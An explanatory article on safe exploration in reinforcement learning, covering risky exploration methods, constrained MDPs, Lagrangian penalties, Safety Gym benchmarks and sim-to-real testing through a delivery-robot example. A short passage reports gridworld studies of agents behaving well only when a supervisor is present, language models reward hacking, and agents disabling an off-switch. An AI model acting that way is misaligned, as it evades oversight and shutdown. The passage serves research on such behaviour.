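# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: risk-averse planning and the problem of interfering with other agents

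## What safe exploration asks of a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting, observing what happens, receiving a number that scores the result, and adjusting what it does next. The agent has to explore, which means taking actions partly to learn about the environment rather than only because they look best now. Some of those actions do irreversible damage. Safe exploration keeps the chance of serious harm below a stated level while the agent is learning as well as afterward.

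Safe exploration concerns the harm an agent does while it learns. An agent can wreck machines in the process even if its final behaviour is harmless. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the wider term "safe reinforcement learning" for work that protects performance or respects safety constraints during learning, after the agent's release, or both.

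### A delivery robot as a Markov decision process

A hypothetical robot carries parcels from a mailroom to an office on the same floor. The direct corridor runs past an open staircase, which the robot can go down but not up. A shelf of glassware stands at the corner by the mailroom. A person who works on the floor walks through the corridor several times a day.

The standard model for a task like this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Here, a state records which of the floor's 40 squares the robot is on and whether it carries a parcel, which makes 80 states. The actions are moving forward, back, left or right. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward $R(s, a)$ is the score for that step, here 1 for each parcel that arrives and 0 otherwise.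 "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include whatever matters for the future. If it matters whether the shelf is still standing or where the person is, the state has to include that too, which takes more than 80 states.

A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. The agent's usual goal, as Kevin Murphy sets it out in his overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is the policy with the highest expected total reward from the starting state $s_0$:

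$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The sum runs over an episode, which for the robot is a working day of 500 steps. Many papers also multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. We can read $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues after each step.

If the robot knew the transition probabilities and rewards, it could compute the best policy without moving. Because it doesn't, it has to choose between actions it already expects to yield reward and actions that would give it new information. Researchers call this the exploration–exploitation trade-off.

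### How ordinary exploration does harm

The simplest way to explore is at random. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action that looks best, but takes a random other action a fraction ε of the time. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the example of ε = 0.1, where the agent takes a random other action 10% of the time.

Suppose a round trip takes the robot ten steps, five of them beside the stairwell, where one of the three other moves sends it down the stairs. On each of those five steps it falls with probability 0.1/3, about 3.3%. That makes 16% per round trip. By the end of the fifth delivery the robot has more likely than not fallen, and by the twentieth the chance is 97%. Knowledge does not help, because the rule ignores how bad an action looks. Murphy gives a table for two actions that makes the point: ε-greedy takes the worse one 5% of the time when the estimated rewards are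 4.90 and 5.10, and also when they are 1.00 and 9.00. (His version includes the best action in the random draw, which halves the 10%.)

Boltzmann exploration fixes that fault. It picks actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\hat R(s,a)/\tau)$, where $\hat R$ is the estimated reward and the "temperature" $\tau$ sets how random the choice is. In Murphy's table, with $\tau = 1$, the worse action has a 45% probability in the close case and a probability that rounds to zero in the lopsided one. But the estimates come from experience, so until the robot has gone down the stairs once, it has no low estimate to steer it away from them.

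More systematic methods send the agent on purpose to places it does not know. The classic one is R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, built on the principle of "optimism in the face of uncertainty". It works like this:

1. The agent keeps a complete model of the environment. At the start, every action in every state leads to an imaginary state that pays the highest possible reward, $R_{\max}$, at every step.
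2. It computes the best plan for the next $T$ steps in this model and follows it.
3. It records where each action really leads. Once it has enough records for an action in a state, it marks that pair as known and replaces the imaginary transition with the observed frequencies.
4. It plans again.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, write the same idea as an exploration bonus, an extra reward $\xi$ that the agent adds in its own planning:

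$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t) + \xi(s_t,a_t)\big)\right]$$

In R-max, the bonus $\xi$ equals the highest possible reward wherever the agent lacks data, and zero elsewhere. Most exploration methods of the time relied on a similar bonus.

In a plan of 100 steps, the robot can earn a reward of 10 by making ten round trips along a corridor it knows. An action it has never tried counts for about 100 in its model. Taking the stairs is one such action, so sooner or later the best plan in the model leads down the stairs.

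Brafman and Tennenholtz's proof for R-max requires more than $(4NTR_{\max}/\varepsilon)^3$ visits to each pair, where $N$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is now the permitted error in average reward. With 80 states, $T = 100$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and an error of 0.01, the robot would need roughly $3 \times 10^{19}$ falls down the stairs. A builder would choose a far smaller number, but even a count of five would require the robot to fall five times, and it may not survive the first fall.

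In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues criticized ε-greedy and R-max for making no attempt to avoid dangerous situations. They added that better exploration could be more dangerous, because an agent that follows one coherent plan over many steps can end up in a much worse situation than one that acts at random.

### Ergodic environments and traps

R-max's guarantee does not help the robot. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, with high probability, the agent comes close to the best achievable average reward in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In every stretch of $T$ steps, the agent either earns close to the best average or has a fair chance of trying something unknown. The number of unknown things is limited, so the poor stretches run out, and enough good ones afterwards make up for them. Kearns and Singh (2002),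 whose E3 algorithm R-max simplifies, write in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that an agent can recover from its "youthful mistakes" because the average runs over such a long time.

The argument holds only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. An environment is ergodic if the agent can reach every state from every other state by following some policy. (Some theorists call this property "communicating" and keep "ergodic" for a stricter one.) Moldovan and Abbeel explain it informally as the condition that any mistake can be forgiven eventually. They complain that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption although it rarely holds in practical problems. Their example is a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own after a crash.

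The foot of the stairs is a trap, meaning a state or set of states that the agent cannot leave and in which it does permanently badly. Not every one-way step leads to a trap, since a door that locks behind the robot might open onto a better corridor. A robot with a cracked axle is also in a trap, wherever it stands. If a caretaker carries the robot back upstairs each evening, it can recover from a fall, which is why so much research assumes regular resets. But carrying the robot upstairs doesn't repair its axle or undo the harm to a person it has knocked down.

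Formally, neither R-max nor E3 requires an ergodic environment, but their guarantees are weaker without one. Both guarantees then compare the agent with what the best policy would earn from the worst starting state. For the robot, that state is the foot of the stairs, where every policy earns nothing, so a robot lying there meets the standard. Brafman and Tennenholtz defend this choice by arguing that an agent with no prior knowledge cannot be expected to guess the right action in a state it sees only once. They also grant that their results are mainly of interest where no such states exist.

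This assumption is common throughout the field. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) argues that much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by studying only ergodic MDPs. Even *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a paper about cautious learning, assumes an ergodic MDP (Assumption 1).

Dropping the assumption without replacing it does not work either. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) shows why with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. The agent can only find out which is which by trying one, and if it picks the wrong one it cannot recover. A safe explorer therefore has to get some of its knowledge from a source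 other than its own trials: a map of the building, a simulator, the similarity between this stairwell and one it has seen before, or a mentor (a person or trusted policy it can ask what to do). Methods differ largely in which of these sources they rely on and in what happens when that source is wrong.

### Chance, ignorance and missing rewards

A fall down the stairs can have quite different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

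Even when the robot knows everything, chance remains a cause of accidents. Suppose the floor beside the stairwell is polished, and one move in 1,000 there slides the robot over the edge. The direct route takes ten steps, and a detour that avoids the stairwell takes 14. The robot knows all of this exactly and maximises its expected total reward over the day. The detour yields 35 parcels. The direct route yields 50 on a day without a fall and about 44 on average, because a fall ends the day early. The robot therefore takes the direct route and falls on 22% of days. Subtracting five parcels' worth of reward for each fall lowers the average only to 43, so it still takes the direct route. The robot has calculated correctly, but an owner who cannot accept a fall on one day in five needs a criterion other than the average.

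Model uncertainty is what the agent does not know about its environment but could learn. The robot sees a dark patch ahead that may be a rug or a stairwell. The patch is not random, and one look from a safe distance would show which it is. García and Fernández make the same distinction between "inherent uncertainty", which comes from the randomness of the system, and "parameter uncertainty", which comes from not knowing the MDP's parameters. More data reduces only parameter uncertainty. When both kinds are present, the agent can underestimate a risk. For example, a robot that has crossed the polished floor 50 times without sliding may treat a 1-in-1,000 danger as no danger at all.

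The glassware example illustrates the remaining cause, a fault in the objective. The robot's reward counts parcels, so if cutting the corner saves a step and knocks over the shelf, the robot will do it even with perfect knowledge and perfect luck. Amodei and colleagues call this a negative side effect, a harmful change the agent makes to its environment that its task did not require, and note that the fault persists "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". They treat side effects as a separate problem from safe exploration. In theory they are, but whoever operates the robot faces both problems at once and can't tell from a broken vase which one caused it.

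### The person in the corridor

The discussion so far has treated the person as part of the environment. In an MDP, what happens next depends on one agent's action. When two agents act, it depends on both actions, and the usual model is a stochastic game. Brafman and Tennenholtz designed R-max for this setting. They point out that the agent can neither control nor accurately predict the other player's choices, and that an adversary may even be able to keep it from learning.

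People walking to meetings make the robot's task more dangerous, even though they aren't adversaries. They step out of doorways or stop to read messages. After a week, they may have learned to walk on the other side, which makes the robot's records of their movements out of date. The robot would never leave the mailroom if it planned for the worst that a person could do.

Caution can also make the robot obstruct the person. Suppose the builder, worried about the shelf, penalises the robot for every difference between the corridor now and how it was that morning. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent with such a penalty would resist all changes, including those that occur naturally and those made by other agents. When the person comes to take a glass from the shelf, the robot has a reason to block them. This is interference, which means that the agent departs from its default course for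 a purpose other than its task. Here, the purpose is to stop a change that someone else would cause.

A robot can obstruct people without meaning to. If it stops across a corridor because standing still is the safest action it knows, it makes it harder for a person to get to a meeting. Yet it has not fallen or broken anything, so it would score perfectly on a count of accidents. Amodei and colleagues thought that avoiding side effects was only a proxy for the real aim of not harming the interests of other agents, including humans. They noted that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

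### The problem as posed in 2016

Many people outside robotics first encountered safe exploration through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper describes an imaginary office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. In Amodei and colleagues' framing, the designer has chosen the right objective and the agent would behave well if its beliefs were correct, but it causes harm because it acts on too little data. The task is to ensure that exploratory actions do not have bad or irrecoverable consequences "that outweigh the long-term value of exploration".

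Under that wording, a fall would be acceptable if the robot learned enough from it. A stated limit on the chance of harm rules out that trade, but someone has to choose the limit and defend it.

Builders could already handle known dangers by hand-coding ways to avoid them. A robot helicopter, for instance, can have a fixed routine that takes over whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accepted that this works when few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but they doubted that anyone could list every way an agent running a power grid could fail. For the general case, they named six approaches that research had taken or might take: performance criteria that account for risk, learning from demonstrations, exploring in simulation, exploring only within bounds known to be safe, oversight by a trusted policy, and oversight by humans.

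The six overlap, and a working system usually needs several of them. The sections below follow the order in which the robot's builder has to decide. The builder first says what must not happen and how to check that it hasn't, then lets the robot practise where falls do little damage. On the real floor, the robot needs a rule about where it may explore, such as going only where it can probably still get home. It also needs ways to plan when outcomes and dynamics are uncertain and when the reward itself may be wrong. Someone must decide when to block an action and when the robot should stop and ask. The later sections cover problems that arise when the robot shares a corridor with other people. Penalties can make it interfere with them, its actions can take away their options, and the fact that they also act and learn can create danger.

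## Stating what must not happen and testing whether it did

The robot's builder could subtract some number of parcels from the reward for each fall. The number is hard to choose, since a penalty of five parcels left the robot on the direct route. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a designer cannot check beforehand which penalty will produce which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, had this problem with a simulated humanoid robot. With a well-chosen penalty, an ordinary algorithm did about as well as their constrained one, but the right penalty depended heavily on the task and they saw no clear way to pick it in advance.

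The alternative is a safety cost, a signal separate from reward that records harm and that the builder keeps under a limit. The builder can set that limit in plain terms, such as falls per day. Someone still has to write the cost function, and one that counts only falls does not protect the glassware. Ray and colleagues respond that human feedback can train cost functions just as it trains reward functions, and that a rule against hitting people is more likely to carry over to a new task than a reward for assembling widgets.

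### A limit on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP) is an MDP with a safety cost $C$ and a limit $d$. The agent looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} C(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that constraints on expected cost are popular because expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward, so the same methods can estimate both.

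Let the cost be 1 when the robot falls and 0 otherwise, with a limit of 0.025 per one-day episode. On the polished floor, each direct trip carries about a 0.5% chance of a slide. Suppose the robot takes the detour on every trip except the last four of the day. It delivers 36 parcels instead of 35 and falls on 2% of days, so its expected cost of 0.02 meets the limit. But over 100 days, the chance of at least one fall is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or 87%. To keep that chance below 5%, the builder would need a limit of about 0.0005 per day, roughly fifty times lower.

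Damage can also vary widely between episodes even when its average stays within a limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with a small MDP in which each move left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and a move right ends both. If the limit on expected damage is 5, the best policy moves left with probability 5/6 each time. Its damage averages 5 but exceeds 10 in 13% of episodes. If damage must stay within 5 in every episode, the best policy moves left five times and then right.

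### Limits on any violation and on every step

An owner who cares whether a fall happens at all can limit its probability directly:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left(s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t \le T\right) \le \delta$$

A limit on the probability of harm differs from a limit on expected cost whenever harm can happen more than once. A robot that breaks one vase on 2.5% of days has the same expected cost as one that breaks 25 vases on one day in 1,000, but the second has only a 0.1% chance of breaking anything on a given day. The second robot therefore does better under a probability limit, which doesn't depend on how many vases break. A limit on conditional value at risk (the average cost over the worst outcomes) would account for that number.

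Probability limits are hard to optimise. According to Wachi and colleagues, most researchers replace them with an approximation or add assumptions. The usual approximation rests on an inequality:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(\text{any unsafe step}) \le \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{number of unsafe steps}]$$

Holding the expected number of unsafe steps below $\delta$ guarantees that the probability of any unsafe step is also below $\delta$, but it may be far stricter than necessary. If the robot lies at the foot of the stairs for 250 steps after a typical fall and each step counts as unsafe, a limit of 0.025 unsafe steps per day allows only one fall in 10,000 days. Mestres and colleagues still used a per-step cost in their experiments, because learning tended to stall when the only signal was whether the whole episode had been safe.

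A builder can also set a limit $\xi_t$ for each step, either on the expected cost at that step or, more strictly, on the cost itself:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left(C(s_t,a_t) \le \xi_t\right) = 1 \quad \text{for every } t$$

Under a per-step limit, the agent cannot offset a dangerous minute with a safe hour. The limit can also change along the way, as speed limits do on a road. If the limit is on expected cost, risk can still accumulate. For example, a 0.1% chance of a fall at each of 500 steps in a day gives a 39% chance of at least one fall that day. The strict version suits planetary exploration and medical treatment, two of the uses Wachi and colleagues list. It also requires the most prior knowledge, because without it an agent facing the "Heaven or Hell" choice cannot be certain of anything about an action it has never tried.

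### Harm compared with what would otherwise have happened

None of these limits shows whether a policy that does well on average makes particular people worse off. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define harm by comparing an action $a$ with a reference action $a'$ for the same individual. Let $Y(a)$ be the outcome that the individual would have under $a$, with higher values better. Among individuals in state $x$, the harm rate is the share whom $a$ leaves worse off, and the harm value is the expected size of the loss:

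$$\mathrm{HR}(x;a,a') = \mathbb{P}\left(Y(a) < Y(a') \mid x\right)$$

$$\mathrm{HQ}(x;a,a') = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\, Y(a') - Y(a)\right) \mid x\right]$$

In an example from Li and colleagues, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest summed outcome, 30, but at each point it leaves two of the four patients worse off than medication would. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and cuts the average harm rate from 1/2 to 1/4. A builder can set a safety constraint that caps the accumulated harm rate, or subtract $\beta$ times the harm rate from the outcome. Li and colleagues show that both methods give the same policy when the cap matches $\beta$.

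The obstacle is that nobody ever observes both outcomes for one patient. Li and colleagues have to assume a correlation $\rho$ between them, which no amount of such data can reveal. With normally distributed outcomes, means $r$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, the harm rate is

$$\mathrm{HR} = \Phi\left(\frac{r_{a'} - r_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{a'}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right)$$

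where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose surgery improves the outcome by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 2. The harm rate is then 36% if $\rho = 0$, 13% if $\rho = 0.9$ and zero if $\rho = 1$, all from the same records. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

The test used 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with 60 months of records each. A policy that ignored harm reached an outcome score of 6.06 with a harm rate of 0.27. With $\beta = 3$ and $\rho = 0$, the score fell to 5.32 and the harm rate to 0.12. The algorithm learned from existing records and did not explore. Its definition of harm compares outcomes within a single time step, so a treatment that hurts this month and helps next year counts as harmful.

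### How a Lagrange multiplier enforces a limit

The most common way to solve a constrained MDP is to put a price on the safety cost and let the algorithm find the price. The price is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. Writing $J_R$ for expected total reward and $J_C$ for expected total cost, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_C(\pi) - d\right)$$

A policy over the limit does arbitrarily badly here, because $\lambda$ can grow without bound. In practice the algorithm alternates between two steps:

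1. It improves the policy a little for the combined signal $R - \lambda C$, as if $\lambda$ were a fixed penalty.
2. It measures the policy's cost and adjusts the price: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\, \lambda + \alpha(J_C - d)\right)$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as "a learned price of constraint violation". Learning it can take many falls. Suppose the robot must choose one route for the whole day, a caretaker carries it upstairs each night, and the builder adjusts $\lambda$ daily with $\alpha = 1$, starting from zero. Suppose too, generously, that the builder knows the exact fall rates. The direct route yields 44 parcels on average with a 22% chance of a fall, and the detour yields 35 with none. The robot takes the direct route until $44 - 0.22\lambda$ drops below 35, which happens when $\lambda$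 reaches about 41. Each day on that route raises $\lambda$ by $0.22 - 0.025 = 0.195$, so the robot switches to the detour only after about 210 days and 46 falls.

Even then the price does not settle. While the robot takes the detour, the price drops by 0.025 a day until the direct route looks best again, and one day on that route pushes it back up. The robot takes the direct route about one day in nine. Its average cost over many days is 0.025, exactly the limit, but on each direct-route day its policy's cost is almost nine times the limit. Setting $\alpha$ to 10 shortens the first phase to 21 days and about five falls, but makes the price swing more widely.

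Starting with a high penalty for falling would avoid those early falls only because this builder already knows the fall rates. A real agent that has never fallen may estimate its chance of falling on the stairs as zero, and multiplying zero by a larger penalty still gives zero.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace the delay to the update rule. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it is still low when costs first rise and still high after they have fallen. The convergence proofs they cite require it to change more slowly than the policy, which implies that many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. Their remedy, borrowed from control engineering, adds one term that responds to the present excess and another that responds to how fast the cost is rising. On a simulated four-legged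 robot, this damped the swings and sharply reduced violations.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the swings get worse when a neural network sets a separate multiplier for each state, and adds a penalty that reacts immediately. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a different controller to steady a single multiplier, but this has been tested only in simulation so far.

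Another algorithm, from Mestres and colleagues, limits each update to changes that should keep the cost within its limit. Among those, it looks for the one closest to the change that would most improve reward. If the estimates are exact and the steps are small enough, a policy that starts safe stays safe at every update, but the builder has to supply that safe first policy.

### Harm during training and harm afterwards

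Testing only the finished policy would not reveal that a robot fell 46 times before settling on the detour. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the final policy's total reward and total cost, along with the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of steps. They acknowledge that the cost rate can hide a bad start if training is long, and that erratic behaviour can produce the same rate as steady behaviour.

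They introduced these measures with Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that OpenAI released in November 2019. A robot (a simple point, a car or a four-legged "Doggo") has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. In the 18 constrained environments it must also avoid dangerous areas, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons or moving objects, depending on the task. Each step with an unsafe contact adds a cost of 1, and the layout changes every episode. The table gives the original results relative to PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost.

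| Algorithm | Final total reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO (ignores cost) | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO with Lagrange multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods almost met the limit by the end, but over all of training they incurred about a quarter of PPO's cost, some of which was within the limit. They also gave up at least two thirds of the reward. Constrained policy optimization, which recalculates its penalty at each update to respect the limit throughout training, did worse on safety than either Lagrangian method.

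*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) extended the suite with speed limits and tasks for several agents. In one task, two agents share control of an ant-like robot, and adding a Lagrange multiplier cut the cost from 894 to zero and the reward by 43%. The usual limit in Safety-Gymnasium is an expected cost of 25 per episode, according to *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With episodes of 1,000 steps, a robot can touch something it should avoid on 25 steps of every episode and still count as safe. The benchmark tests whether an algorithm can keep the expected cost within a limit, so a good score is no evidence that the algorithm can prevent a fatal fall, which must not happen even once.

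Agents often exceed that budget while learning. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that two well-known constrained methods repeatedly broke the limit on two Safety Gym tasks, especially early in training but also after they had converged. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measured the problem on eight faster simulated tasks, with 500 million steps of training and ten runs per method. For four of the methods, they tracked how far the cost exceeded the limit of 25 on average over training. In a task where a humanoid must walk below a speed limit, all four ended within the cost limit, but three had broken it during training. P3O most often earned the highest reward among safe policies, but it also had the most violations during training on nearly every task. Its average excess on the humanoid task was larger than the budget itself. The multiplier with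 Stooke and colleagues' extra terms violated the limit less than the plain multiplier on every task where either violated it.

Mestres and colleagues report the share of training episodes with at least one violation, which is closer to what a robot's owner wants to know. Their method kept that share low throughout training on a drone task with moving obstacles, while PPO traded safety for reward. All training took place in simulation, and the physical drone and humanoid ran only finished policies.

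### What a record without failures supports

Suppose a finished policy falls with probability $p$ in each episode. The chance of $n$ independent episodes without a fall is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that the record does not rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a policy doesn't fall in 300 test episodes, the builder can claim only that its fall rate is below about 1%. One fall raises that bound to about 1.6%. A policy that falls on 2% of days has a 7.5% chance of getting through 128 test episodes without a fall, and 128 is the number Tomilin and colleagues used for each final policy. Keeping the risk of a fall over 100 days below 5% requires a daily rate of 0.05%, and the builder needs about 5,840 episodes without a fall to support that rate. At one episode per day, that takes 16 years.

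The calculation assumes that episodes are independent and take place under the conditions the robot will later meet, so three hundred days on a dry floor provide little evidence about safety on a wet one. If the claim is that a learning algorithm trains safely, each training run counts as one trial, and ten runs without an accident support only an accident rate below 26% per run. Tomilin and colleagues found that even estimating average scores takes several runs. On two of their tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so the results looked more certain than they did after 20 runs.

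The evidence is weaker still if the policy changes as the robot learns. If the robot updates its policy every ten episodes, 300 episodes without a fall cover 30 different policies. The 1% bound then applies to their average fall rate. The newest policy has run for only ten episodes, which support a rate below 26%. The other 290 are evidence about the newest policy only if something links it to the old ones, such as a cap on how much each update can change the robot's behaviour. Exploration weakens that link, because the robot deliberately goes to places that its record does not cover.

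The guarantee that Mestres and colleagues prove relies on such a link, and it too weakens with each update. If each update has probability $\bar\delta$ of using estimates that are too inaccurate, the safety bound holds through $K$ updates with probability at least $1 - K\bar\delta$. For $\bar\delta = 0.001$, this lower limit is 90% after 100 updates and zero after 1,000. A smaller $\bar\delta$ requires more data. Even at 0.001, estimating a fall probability to within 0.01 takes at least 166,000 episodes per update under their formula. Their experiments did not meet this requirement, and Mestres and colleagues note that the policies were much safer in practice than the theory guarantees.

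### A score the agent does not see

All these tests count only what the cost function records. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced small environments for cases where the agent's signals leave something out. Each is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells. The agent observes a reward $R$, while a performance function $R^*$, hidden from the agent, measures what the designers want, including safety. The paper calls an environment a robustness problem if the two functions are the same and a specification problem if they differ.

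In the "absent supervisor" grid, for example, a shortcut to the goal crosses a tile that carries a punishment only when a supervisor is present. The agent can tell whether one is. The hidden score penalises the shortcut either way, so it exposes an agent that behaves well only under observation. (Another grid, in which the agent must not push a box into a corner, tests for side effects.)

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models from 2025 on text versions of these grids without telling them the rules. In the absent supervisor grid, GPT-5-mini earned 28 points of visible reward and 13 of hidden performance. All four models nearly solved Island Navigation, the suite's safe-exploration task, where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. They had no training on the grid, so they must have already had the knowledge they needed.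 The result therefore does not show that they can learn safely when they lack that knowledge.

An agent can also get a good hidden score by accident. One grid tests whether an agent disables its own off-switch, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored close to the maximum. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile that shuts it down for an object to collect. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the visible reward, the gap between the visible and hidden scores widened because the models settled on behaviors that earned reward before they had found the safe policy.

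The hidden score combines task performance and safety in one number, so an agent that does nothing can score lower than one that reaches the goal dangerously. Leike and colleagues also wrote a separate performance function for each grid, and they leave open how to find one that works beyond that grid.

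## Exploring in simulators and sandboxes before the real world

The robot trained with the Lagrange multiplier fell 46 times while learning. In a simulator, those falls would have used only computing time. The builder therefore has to decide how much of the learning must happen in the real world.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, note that a learner can try unsafe policies in simulation without real risk, and that simulated experience is often orders of magnitude cheaper and faster to collect. The builder can also start the simulated robot anywhere, including at the edge of the top step, and restart it after every fall, so even R-max does no damage there.

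### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator is a program that computes the next state from the current state and action, so it contains an estimate of the transition probabilities. Researchers call the mismatch between the simulator and reality the sim-to-real gap.

Suppose 2% of steps turn out differently in reality, independently of one another. A plan of $n$ steps then meets at least one difference with probability

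$$1 - 0.98^n$$

The chance of at least one difference between the simulator and the real world is 18% for a ten-step plan and 64% for a 50-step plan. Most differences are harmless, such as a wheel that slips by a centimetre. If one in 20 differences causes a fall, the 50-step plan has about a 5% chance of a fall.

Errors in real simulators also cluster. Suppose the simulated floor has normal grip everywhere, but the real floor beside the stairwell is polished. In the simulator, the direct route yields 50 parcels a day and never ends in a fall, so the robot takes it however strict the safety limit is. On the real floor, the robot falls on 22% of days. More simulated practice would only give it a more exact estimate of the wrong fall rate. Optimisation makes this worse, because a robot searching for the best-looking plan will tend to find plans that look good only because of an error in the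 simulator.

A common remedy is domain randomization, which trains the policy in many versions of the simulator with different settings for friction, weight or motor strength. A stricter method, SPiDR, adds a penalty in states where the versions predict different outcomes. Both help with dangers that the builder thought to vary. But if the simulated floor has no staircase, every version predicts that the robot can drive straight across. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) similarly argues that current methods either sacrifice efficiency for robustness or fail to ensure safety when reality contains dynamics that nobody modelled.

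### Recorded data and demonstrations

Offline reinforcement learning can avoid this fault by using records of the real floor. The agent learns from a fixed log of states, actions and results, without taking any actions of its own. If an older robot has delivered parcels for a year, its log includes data from the real polished floor.

The log covers only what the older robot did. If that robot always took the detour, the log has no data on the direct route, and a learner may overestimate that route's value. It would then prefer the direct route, and could discover the mistake only by acting. Offline methods therefore tend to be pessimistic, subtracting a penalty from the estimated value of actions for which the log has little data. The resulting policy stays close to what the older robot did, including anything it did badly.

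Demonstrations are records of someone doing the task well. The builder might steer the robot by remote control for a few days and train a policy to choose the same action in each state. The robot then behaves well from the first day without a reward function. But a skilled driver never lets the robot drift to the edge of the stairs, so it has no example of how to recover if its own small steering errors take it there. The demonstrations also don't show why the driver avoided the stairs, since a driver who stayed away out of habit would leave the same record as one who knew the danger.

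### Testing a simulator-trained policy on old records

Tangri and Calliess use recorded data to check a policy that was trained in simulation before it acts. A safe baseline policy $\pi$ already runs on the real floor, and its log shows the safety cost of each step. The builder wants to know what a new candidate policy $\tilde\pi$ would have cost. The method reweights each recorded step by how much more likely the candidate would have been to take the same actions up to that point:

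$$\rho_{0:t} = \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

The average of the reweighted costs estimates the candidate's expected cost. Tangri and Calliess compute an upper confidence bound from this average and deploy the candidate only if the bound is within the limit. The bound stays valid however often the builder checks it, so the test can stop as soon as there is enough data.

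Suppose the baseline takes the direct route on 10% of trips and the candidate would take it on 90%. Each recorded direct trip then gets a weight of 9, and each detour a weight of 1/9. The weights multiply across an episode, so an episode of five direct trips has a weight of about 59,000. A few such episodes can dominate the estimate, and the bound stays loose until the log is very long. For this reason, Tangri and Calliess keep the candidate close to the baseline during training. Reweighting can't reveal the dangers of the direct route if the baseline never takes it.

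A bad simulator does not weaken the guarantee. It produces candidates that fail the test or need more data to pass. The guarantee also survives repeated updates, unlike the one from Mestres and colleagues. In the simplest version of Tangri and Calliess's scheme, test number $k$, counting from zero, gets a share of a total error budget $\alpha$:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\alpha}{(k+1)(k+2)}$$

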